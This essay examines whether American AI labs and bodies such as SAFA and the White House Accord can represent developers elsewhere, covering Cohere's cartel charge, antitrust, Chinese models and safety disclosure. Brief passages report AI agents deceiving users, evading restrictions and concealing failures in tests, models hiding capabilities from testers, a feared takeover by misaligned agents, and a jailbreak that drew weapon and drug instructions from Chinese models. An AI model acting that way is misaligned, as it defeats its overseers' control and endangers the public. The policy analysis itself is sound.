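A developer can be represented in a body without taking part in it. Most citizens never sit in a parliament, and most small companies send nobody to the trade associations that lobby for them. The membership lists of the FMF and the White House Accord therefore don't show whether American firms could represent developers in Hangzhou or Bengaluru, which depends on what representation involves.

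### What it takes to represent someone

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several senses of the word in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Four of them apply to a governance body:

- The people represented have authorised someone to act in their name, as voters do at an election.
- They can hold that person to account afterwards, by demanding an explanation or choosing someone else.
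- The representative resembles them in ways that matter, as a good survey sample resembles the population.
- The representative acts for them, pursuing their interests and responding to what they want.

A lawyer need not resemble a client, but has the client's authority, can lose the job, and has a duty to act in the client's interest. Pitkin thought authorisation and accountability were not enough for representation, because they describe how the relationship begins and ends but not what the representative does in between. She gave most weight to acting for people. On her account, a representative may sometimes go against their wishes, but one who keeps doing so needs a good reason based on their interests.

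Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) addresses a different question: who should have a say in the first place. A common answer is everyone whose interests the decision affects. Goodin argued that because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, this principle has to include everyone the decision might affect, which for many decisions is nearly everyone on earth. Robert Nozick had already offered a well-known counterexample in 1974: a woman's choice of husband matters a great deal to each of her suitors, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote. Business has many similar cases. OpenAI's prices affect Mistral, for example, but nobody thinks Mistral should help set them. Some theorists therefore reserve a say for the people a decision binds, and think those it merely affects are owed less.

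Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished between power that is legitimate because people have a real part in the decision and power that is legitimate because the decision solves their problems. Central banks rely mainly on results for their legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf argued that results can justify a policy most easily when nearly everyone gains from it. When some people gain at the expense of others, the losers will want to know who decided, and good average results won't satisfy them.

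### The argument against representation

The case that American firms can't represent developers elsewhere has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The body's rules reach developers who don't belong to it.
2. Those developers didn't choose the members and can't remove them.
3. Their interests differ from the members' on cost, openness, language and market access.
4. So the body doesn't represent them.

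A lack of representation in an AI governance body becomes a grievance for outside developers when the body's rules are said to reach them. Nobody minds that a chess club in Ohio doesn't represent bakers in Pune, because the club's decisions don't affect the bakers.

An American body's rules could reach outsiders most directly through the law. The July framework, which Hassabis set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would eventually make its tests a legal condition of entering the American market, whereas SAFA has no legal backing.

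Private standards can still bind outsiders when someone else adopts them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down plastic conduit, a rival product. Many local governments copied the association's electrical code into law, so the vote helped keep plastic conduit out of buildings. Insurers or large customers could similarly require AI developers to follow a private standard.

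A third route is the timing of releases. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed the wide release of new models under pressure from the Trump administration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), the delays seemed to surprise other countries that rely on American technology and led to talks between the European Union and Washington over access. Those countries felt the effects of a decision that didn't bind them, so Nozick's example fits them better than it fits a company that must pass an American test. They have a good claim to be notified and consulted, but a weaker claim to a vote.

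The July framework's rules apply to outsiders. The Accord binds only its six signatories, and SAFA's standards would reach outsiders only if buyers, insurers or governments adopted them.

### Choosing and removing the members

No developer outside the United States chose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to plan SAFA. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that he had discussed the July plan with virtually every major AI lab, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* adds that he briefed European officials. But consultation is weaker than authorisation, because the people consulted can't stop the plan.

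Hassabis also wrote that any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a model that met the benchmarks. The status carries duties and prestige, but he did not attach a vote to it, so a Chinese company could become a Frontier Lab, submit every model for testing and still have no part in choosing the board. The framework does reserve board seats for open-source representatives, but Hassabis didn't specify how they would be chosen. If developers of open models around the world elected them, Zhipu and Mistral would have a representative in Pitkin's full sense. Representatives picked by the founders would only resemble those developers in some ways.

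The only other control outsiders have is to ignore the body. A company that doesn't need American customers loses little by doing so, but one that does would have to leave the American market, which is a much more expensive way to protest than voting against a board member.

### Where interests differ

The simplest difference between developers is the share of their staff needed to prepare a model for outside testing, because the staff time required grows much more slowly than the company does. If preparation tied up 35 people, that would be one in twenty of the roughly 700 employees Cohere had in June 2026, but half the staff of a 70-person start-up.

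Under the July framework, developers would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses discovered after release. The seller of a closed model can do that on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies already in circulation. A rule that looks neutral would thus impose a requirement that only developers of closed models can meet.

Language affects both the tests and the list of dangers. Hassabis sensibly wants models to produce reasoning that humans can read, but a tester who reads only English will learn little from reasoning in Hindi. The choice of dangers matters more. In June 2026, Google proposed the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, a regulator that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that the company treats catastrophic misuse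 as exceptional and leaves most other harms to existing law. Gondwe argues that this law is poorly suited to harms that build up slowly through dependency and repeated decisions. People in a country with weaker consumer and privacy laws would have even less protection.

The conflict is sharpest over markets. Gondwe notes that Google wants its regulator to weigh safety against speed to market in a global race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defends a coordinated slowdown partly on the ground that American developers could gain time for safety work without losing the country's lead in AI. These aims are understandable for an American company, but a body whose members want to stay ahead of Chinese developers can't also represent those developers on matters that affect the race.

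Nationality is still a poor guide to what a company wants. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five American firms and finds basic disagreements. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a dangerous release. OpenAI would build up the government's existing testing centre but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to block a release. Microsoft's 2023 plan called for licences, while Meta rejects any review before release. If Anthropic can't represent Meta on this question, we shouldn't expect it to represent a Chinese developer such as Zhipu.

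The disagreement also helps outsiders. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge used the term "surrogate representation" for a legislator who speaks for people in other districts, as when a gay member of Congress speaks for gay people across the country. Nvidia's campaign for open models gives Zhipu similar representation in Washington, where Zhipu has little influence of its own. But this lasts only as long as it suits Nvidia, and Zhipu can't replace Nvidia if Nvidia's position changes.

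Developers in every country share some interests. An AI-assisted pandemic would hurt people everywhere, and a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring harsher rules for all companies. An American body could act in the interests of Indian and Chinese developers quite well when testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, even if those developers had not chosen it. It could not do so when deciding who pays for the test, whether open models may exist, or who may sell where. The argument against representation therefore holds for every outsider on authorisation and accountability, but whether an American body can act in outsiders' interests depends on the subject.

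### Cohere's charge of a cartel

The loudest complaint from a developer outside the United States has come from Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses and governments. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Gomez accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel under the pretext of protecting the public. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but objects to a handful of dominant companies writing the rules for everyone while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

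Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the American securities regulator gave three credit-rating agencies an official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. The agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they graded. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, though Gomez leaves out that the regulator had recognised several more in between, which then disappeared through mergers. The three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so the makers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

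Credit rating agencies are the better comparison. SAFA plans to accredit auditors, and under the Accord each company hires its own auditor. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator paid that much has a reason to please its client, as the rating agencies did. But the agencies' position depended on official recognition, which no government has given SAFA.

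Gomez applies the word "cartel" both to a proposed agreement to slow the improvement of models and to a shared test for biological risks. In economics a cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit output, fix prices or divide up a market. The word fits the agreement reasonably well, since slower improvement would limit what buyers can get, but it fits the test badly, since such a test needn't restrict anything except dangerous releases.

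He also has commercial reasons for making the charge. Cohere sells itself as an alternative for customers who don't want to depend on American suppliers, and it reported a surge of enquiries after Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Also in June, Gomez called the idea of a pause stupid and unrealistic and said Canada and Europe ought to accelerate, according to Boursorama's *IA : le patron de Cohere alerte sur la dépendance technologique de l’Europe*. He may still be right about who writes the rules, but his business interests and his comments suggest he would oppose a slowdown whoever wrote them.

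Gomez also does not speak for every excluded developer. He told AFP in the same interview that few countries can afford to build their own models, and that democracies should work together to create a number of champions. His proposal could include an Indian company, but it leaves out China, whose technological advance he presents as a reason for Europe to act.

The labs' public case partly answers Gomez. Amodei writes that the industry should slow down only enough for safety work to keep up, and that outside evaluators should confirm that companies have taken the time. He says Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics called this regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to protect an incumbent. He also prefers a law covering every American frontier company to a private deal among a few. By November, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was asking for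 legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Hassabis's framework would exempt start-ups and academic projects whose models fall below the frontier. These points weaken the charge that the labs want private control, but they don't address Gomez's complaint about who takes part, because a law that Congress passes after listening to American labs gives Canadians no more say than a private agreement would.

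### The antitrust dispute

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote in September that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three labs needed no waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

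Lehane's view and Amodei's are compatible, because the law treats talking about safety differently from agreeing to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains the difference with a policy statement that the two American antitrust agencies issued in 2014. The agencies assured companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as a malware signature or a way to block the malware, but didn't extend that assurance to prices, output or business plans. A report on how someone defeated a model's safeguards looks like that technical information, while a promise to release nothing until March looks like information about output or business plans.

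Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that the labs needed special treatment. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission under Trump, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", and his predecessor under Biden, Lina Khan, said existing laws were enough. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any lab that had a specific worry. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the labs' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

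The labs' worry has some basis. Just Security says that official guidance on a proposed collaboration often takes months, which is too slow when companies need to respond to an attack. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging an agreement to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, which show that several chief executives liked the same idea but not that they made a deal.

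The dispute matters to developers abroad because antitrust law is the closest thing they have to a way of holding these firms accountable. They can't vote a member out of SAFA, but a company that loses American sales because of an unlawful agreement can sue in an American court. Mondaq therefore advises companies that collaborate on safety to consider whom they might be shutting out. But American antitrust law mostly protects competition in American commerce, so Mistral could use it over lost sales in New York, while a developer that sells only in India generally could not. A broad exemption would remove even Mistral's remedy without giving outsiders another way to object.

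### Countries that use frontier AI without building it

Most countries have no company in Cohere's position. South Africa's TechCentral argues that under Hassabis's plan Washington would still grant frontier access at its discretion, and that for countries without a frontier lab "a smoother gate is still a gate". It also quotes Tom Wheeler, who fears that a process confined to companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments look busy.

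*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes the choice these countries faced in July 2026. Within two weeks, the United Nations opened a dialogue on AI governance, Hassabis published his framework, and Xi Jinping unveiled a cooperation body aimed at developing countries. Pax Silica, the US-led group of states that coordinates supply chains for chips and minerals, was already running. Schoemaker argues that states with few resources could choose which of these to join but had little chance to shape any of them. If that is right, joining is weak evidence of consent, because a government may sign up to an American standard to avoid worse access to American models, whether or not it thinks the standard is fair.

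Replacing American firms with Chinese ones wouldn't help much. Chatham House warns that for many countries, American and Chinese AI are both foreign technology, shaped by the languages and social systems of a few powerful states. WACC's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* adds that trade agreements already limit developing countries' ability to write their own data rules.

These critics mostly speak for governments and the public, whose interests can differ from those of local developers. An Indian start-up might welcome light rules that leave Indian users exposed, and strict American tests might protect those users better than the start-up would. A governance body could therefore represent the public badly even if every developer in the world had a vote in it.

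### The case for a small American body

One reply is that American firms don't represent anyone else and don't need to. Companies may make promises about their own conduct, and the six that signed the Accord didn't ask Mistral's permission because they bound only themselves. This is a complete answer for the Accord as it stands, but a weaker one for SAFA, whose standards could later reach developers of open models. Whatever the founders intended, the rules bind a non-member once it can't ignore them without losing customers or a market.

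Others point to expertise. The people who know how frontier models fail mostly work at the companies that build them, and Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that these firms already have internal safety systems, so what they lack is independent standard-setting and auditing. Pitkin took this kind of argument seriously because she thought that the more a question has a correct answer that experts can find, the less a representative has to consult anyone. Experts can come close to settling whether a model can write working malware, but not how much risk to accept for the sake of cheaper medicine, since engineers in San Francisco have no special knowledge of what people in Lagos would choose. Expertise therefore justifies letting these firms design the tests, but it does little to justify letting them choose the pass mark.

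Speed may be the strongest consideration. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. If he is even roughly right, waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree on a protocol would be reckless. Small groups can move quickly, as the six companies did when they signed the Accord 17 days after the essay appeared. But SAFA has only three founders and still hadn't launched nearly five months after Hassabis's proposal, so a short membership list doesn't guarantee speed. An emergency is a much stronger reason to start before everyone has joined than to keep others out once the first rules exist.

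Another reply, based on Scharpf's idea of legitimacy from results, is that good safety rules protect everyone. If American testing stops a model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen, people in Nairobi are safer too, and it would be odd for them to object that nobody consulted them. This argument is persuasive for catastrophic risks, where interests are most closely aligned. But it depends on the rules working, which outsiders who can't see the test results have to take on trust. It also doesn't answer the objection of a company that bears the costs of a rule but gets the same protection as its competitors.

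The last reply is that companies should not represent countries at all. Nobody elected Gomez to speak for Canada, or Zhipu's founder to speak for China, and a country's government has a better claim. Gomez largely agrees. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants solutions to come from the public and government, with industry consulted and countries coordinating globally. Ramos likewise argues in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that democracies have to build the institutions that oversee these companies.

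Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards among themselves, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Beijing, not Anthropic, would represent Chinese developers, and it would do so later, on terms that others had already drafted. Beijing has shown little interest in that role. China called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

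Leaving representation to governments is a good principle, but it works only if governments have a forum for it. The July framework would put the body under federal oversight, which would give American voters an indirect voice, but it offers no seat to the governments of Canada, France or India.

### One testing rule and four developers

Suppose a body with SAFA's founders gets the legal backing that Hassabis wanted, and every frontier model must spend 30 days in testing before anyone sells it in the United States. Suppose also that the best American, Chinese, Canadian and French models meet the threshold for testing, and that India's best model falls below it.

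| Developer | Did it consent? | How can it object? | What does it pay? | Does the rule bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American member | Yes, as a founder or by joining | A vote in the body, American courts, Congress | Fees, staff time and a month's delay | Yes |
| Cohere or Mistral | No | An American lawsuit, or a request from its government to Washington | Staff time and a month's delay | Yes, for American sales |
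| Chinese open-weight developer | No | A protest through Beijing | Little, if it earns little in the United States | On paper, for American sales |
| Indian emerging developer | No | A request through New Delhi, which has no seat | No direct cost, but a wait for new American models | Not yet |

Cohere is the worst off. It can't easily leave the North American market, its largest source of revenue, and it bears the same delay as the American members without having a vote. If it joined the body, it would also have to pay membership fees, but it could argue for a shorter test or lighter demands on small companies, even if it then lost the vote.

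The Chinese developer can publish its weights on the first day. American cloud companies would have to wait before offering the model, so much of the burden would fall on American hosts and their customers. The American members would also be releasing their own models a month later than before. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months, and a 30-day wait that only Americans observed would cut that gap by roughly a seventh. The gap would shrink only once, because a constant delay moves every release back by the same month. A gap of that size is hard to reconcile with Mark Zuckerberg's warning that holding back a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead. But the members would still have a strong commercial reason to want the rule extended to China.

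Whether the Indian developer has to take the test depends almost entirely on how the body defines the frontier. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, a company that stays two years behind will never have to take it. The company could then sell a 2028 model that is as dangerous as the American models of 2026 without testing it. If the body instead fixes the threshold at a given level of dangerous capability, the company will eventually have to take the test, perhaps just as its models become good enough to compete abroad. A fixed threshold is safer, but it would bind the company to a standard that other firms had written years before.

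## Chinese developers and their place in AI governance

If a safety rule binds only American labs, a Chinese developer can ignore it and publish an equally capable model some months later. The rule's effect depends on how long that delay is and on what safety measures Chinese developers take under their own government's rules.

### The main companies and their models

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the Chinese developer best known abroad. It belongs to High-Flyer, a trading firm that funded its research with few conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025). By September 2026, DeepSeek was preparing to list on the stock market and had launched V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new design, according to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek To Brief UN Security Council This Week*.

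Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. White's *Eight Days in China* reports that Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and can divide a job among 300 AI agents working in parallel. Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion parameters. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* reported that Moonshot described K3 as the largest open-weight model ever built and planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

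Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, released Qwen 3.6-27B two days after Kimi K2.6. The Qwen model has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3 and fits on a single good graphics card when compressed. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, built GLM 5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and StepFun also train large models.

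Nearly all the notable Chinese models of 2025 were open-weight, and Chinese engineers told ChinaTalk that they were following DeepSeek's example. Competition pushed other developers to open their models too. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek*, the Stanford brief that The Decoder was reporting on, that state support has also played a substantial part, but they see no guarantee that it will continue.

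Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new models on the site that companies and researchers had adapted for their own purposes were based on a Chinese model. These figures are a poor measure of total use because they leave out closed models, which can't be downloaded.

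### How far they trail American models

80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models lag American ones by six and a half months, a figure that comes from comparing them with earlier American models. A lag in months is more useful for judging a rule than a difference in points, because it shows how long only the companies bound by the rule have a dangerous ability.

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) gave an older estimate of three to six months as of May 2025. Both estimates are too rough for the difference between them to show a trend, but they suggest that Chinese developers have roughly kept pace with a fast-moving frontier.

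The Stanford brief used two other measures. The first, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. By the end of 2025, the best Chinese open-weight models scored almost as high as the leading closed models. The second, Chatbot Arena, is a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Twenty-two releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best open American model there. That is a big lead among open models, but it doesn't show how far Chinese models trail closed American ones, and voters' preferences are a poor guide to whether a model can do something dangerous.

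In June 2026 Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, predicted that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, known for its hacking ability, before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations in April, so a match at the end of December would mean a lag of about eight months. Tang runs a competitor and has reason to be optimistic, and ChinaTalk allows that he could be off by a few months. But his forecast concerns hacking, an ability that safety rules are meant to control and that an average over many benchmarks may hide.

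Published scores could mislead, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than it is in practical work. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap in what labs can build is probably wider than the gap in what they publish. Chip supply may keep it from closing, since the leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. For a rule on misuse, though, the gap between published models is the relevant one, because attackers can get those models.

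### A rule that binds only American labs

When a new AI ability first appears, an American-led body's rules can bind every developer that has it, but only until a developer outside the body gains the same ability.

Suppose three American labs build models that can help amateurs break into hospital computers, and that without safeguards there would be 100 successful attacks a month. A rule requires the labs to add safeguards that stop 90 of these attacks. After *n* months, a Chinese developer not bound by the rule publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Users can remove any safeguards it has, so attackers switch to it and successful attacks return to 100 a month.

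With no rule, there would be 2,400 attacks over two years. A rule binding every developer would prevent 2,160 of them. The American rule would prevent 90 a month, but only for the first *n* months. The attack numbers are invented, but the values of *n* come from the estimates above and from the FMF's definition of a frontier model.

| Delay (*n*) | Basis | Attacks prevented in two years | Share of what a universal rule would prevent |
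|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Low end of Recorded Future's 2025 range | 270 | 12.5% |
| 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours | 585 | 27% |
| 8 months | Tang's forecast for matching Mythos | 720 | 33% |
| 12 months | The FMF's margin for a frontier model | 1,080 | 50% |

With *n* at six and a half months, the American rule achieves about a quarter of what a universal rule would. When the Chinese model appears, the rule still covers three of the four developers with the ability, or 75%, but it stops almost none of the attacks, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model to misuse AI.

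The example probably understates the importance of the first months. Defenders can also use the safeguarded American models to find and repair weaknesses. Suppose that by the time the Chinese model appears, they have made enough repairs to halve the number of later attacks, and that they would have made these repairs with or without the rule. The American rule then achieves 43% of what a universal rule would, because it is in force while hospitals are most vulnerable.

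It also exaggerates how easily attackers can switch. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most amateurs would have to use a copy hosted by a company, and governments can regulate hosting companies. This obstacle is temporary, since smaller models tend to gain the same abilities later.

Partial coverage works much better against accidents than against misuse. A lab that properly monitors its own AI agents reduces the risk of losing control of them, whatever its competitors do. A Chinese lab without such monitoring adds a separate risk, but it doesn't cancel the American improvement. The White House Accord is about internal controls and mostly addresses accidents, so the absence of Chinese companies weakens it less than it would weaken a rule on safeguards against misuse.

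Following such rules needn't shrink American labs' lead by much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing for dangerous capabilities might cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a top model. People at AI labs told the blog that staffing and complexity were the larger burden. Heavy safeguards can also drive legitimate users, including defenders, to models from developers the rules don't cover, as Hugging Face's experience showed.

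Adding China would close most of the gap in coverage. American and Chinese developers make the vast majority of the models able to power agents that could carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in the same newspaper, concludes that a scheme without Beijing would become a Western club and invite a rival Chinese set of standards. It also notes that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers don't cover them.

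In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would lengthen the delay, *n*, for users outside China even if Chinese labs caught up at the same speed.

### How China regulates its developers

Chinese AI companies already answer to a powerful regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the internet. A company that offers a public chatbot in China must assess its security and register its algorithms with the agency. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file.

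China's AI rules protect the Chinese public from harmful content and the state from content it dislikes, but they do much less about what a model could help someone do abroad. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and products that the domestic public can't use, so they largely don't cover a company that publishes model weights for foreigners to download.

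China's official guidance on AI risk has moved further than its law. On 14 September 2026 the country's cybersecurity standards committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration. The new risk list includes models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them or hide what they can do, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). It also covers AI agents whose access to networks and files could cause real harm if they are poorly monitored. American labs have similar concerns. But the framework is guidance, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found that it sets no mandatory duties based on a model's level of capability.

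State testing is still closer to the older concerns. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July to build a safety benchmark. It will use automated attacks and human review to rate models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. A 2024 Chinese standard on generative AI services also lists 31 risks in five categories, including content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of other people's rights. If the institute is using that list, a model could score very well on the benchmark even if it were highly capable of designing a pathogen.

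Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments arranged by a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments covered testing models by attacking them, safety teams and openness about risks. Zhipu had also signed the international commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. DeepSeek says in its public documents that it evaluates its models for safety, has people attack them and runs an internal system for managing risk.

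China has no close equivalent of the government institutes in Britain and the United States that test frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as their counterpart. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it was a network of existing organisations whose main job was to represent China in international discussions. As of June 2025, it didn't appear to be set up to test models itself. American-led bodies could therefore talk to the association, but it couldn't give them the test results that shared rules would depend on.

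China may introduce broader rules. In November 2026, Chinese officials described planned safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to use, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of news reports. The standards would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The officials gave no text or timetable.

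The United States and China now each have half of a working system for testing AI models. American labs test for the most dangerous capabilities, but largely voluntarily. Chinese regulators can compel a company to run tests before it launches a service, but most of the tests they require don't cover those capabilities. If Beijing were willing, adding such tests to China's existing registration process might be easier than creating an American regulator from nothing.

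### What Chinese developers publish about safety

SemiAnalysis, based in California, tried to measure how much Chinese developers disclose. It looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Of these models, 741 were product models and 116 were research models.

For each model, the researchers recorded its release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched its documentation, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted numbers and substantial findings specific to that model, on subjects such as harmful output, resistance to attempts to defeat its safeguards, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a company's statement that it had trained the model to be safe.

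They found such results for 31 models (3.6%), and only nine models (1.1%) had results available by launch. Another 813 had no safety disclosure at all. The remaining 13 presumably had disclosures too vague or general to count.

The headline figure is easy to misread because the researchers didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A developer that published thorough tests of its best model and also released eight smaller versions would score one in nine, or 11%. Companies differ in how they name and divide their models, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them. The count also gives a small model from 2021 the same weight as the strongest model of 2026, although the small one didn't need a bioweapons test. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major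 launches, but they would also score well below 100% by this method.

More worryingly, the same study found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the three gravest dangers. Counting small models can't explain this finding, because it covers only the best ones. The companies may have run the tests privately, as SemiAnalysis said it had measured disclosure, not testing.

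Evidence about the models themselves is limited, mixed and partly old. In late 2025, staff at the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives within about five minutes. They wrote in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that OpenAI had long since blocked the trick they used. Both models are now well out of date. More recently, Reuters reported that Chinese AI agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests, much as American ones have.

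The disclosure record matters because the FMF requires members to acknowledge the risks publicly and publish guidelines for evaluating them. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* reports that the heads of China's leading developers have rarely spoken in public about AI that could evade control or cause a catastrophe. Even if the FMF's members would accept them, several of these companies would need to change what they say and publish before they could join. A Chinese company that wanted to meet both conditions could do so fairly easily.

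### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Chinese developers had a chance to speak on these subjects at the United Nations on 23 September 2026, when France convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

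About two days before the UN Security Council meeting, sources told Reuters that DeepSeek would be among the companies briefing the Council and that Moonshot had also been invited. One source said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't plan to attend, but that plans might change. The state-run Global Times welcomed the news. The economist Liu Gang said in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) that the invitations might reflect a wider recognition that AI governance needs all the major players.

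Neither company appears to have spoken. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists four invited speakers: the scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua would have had good reason to mention a Chinese speaker. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*, published just before the meeting, listed the same three American companies.

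It is unclear why the Chinese companies didn't speak. They may have declined, Beijing may have preferred its ambassador to speak for China, or the arrangements may have fallen through. But if Reuters' sources were right about the invitations, the organisers did not exclude Chinese companies.

The American executives asked for substantial international coordination on AI. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and systems for reporting incidents quickly. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check each other's commitments. Delangue warned of an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and argued for more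 open-source AI. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

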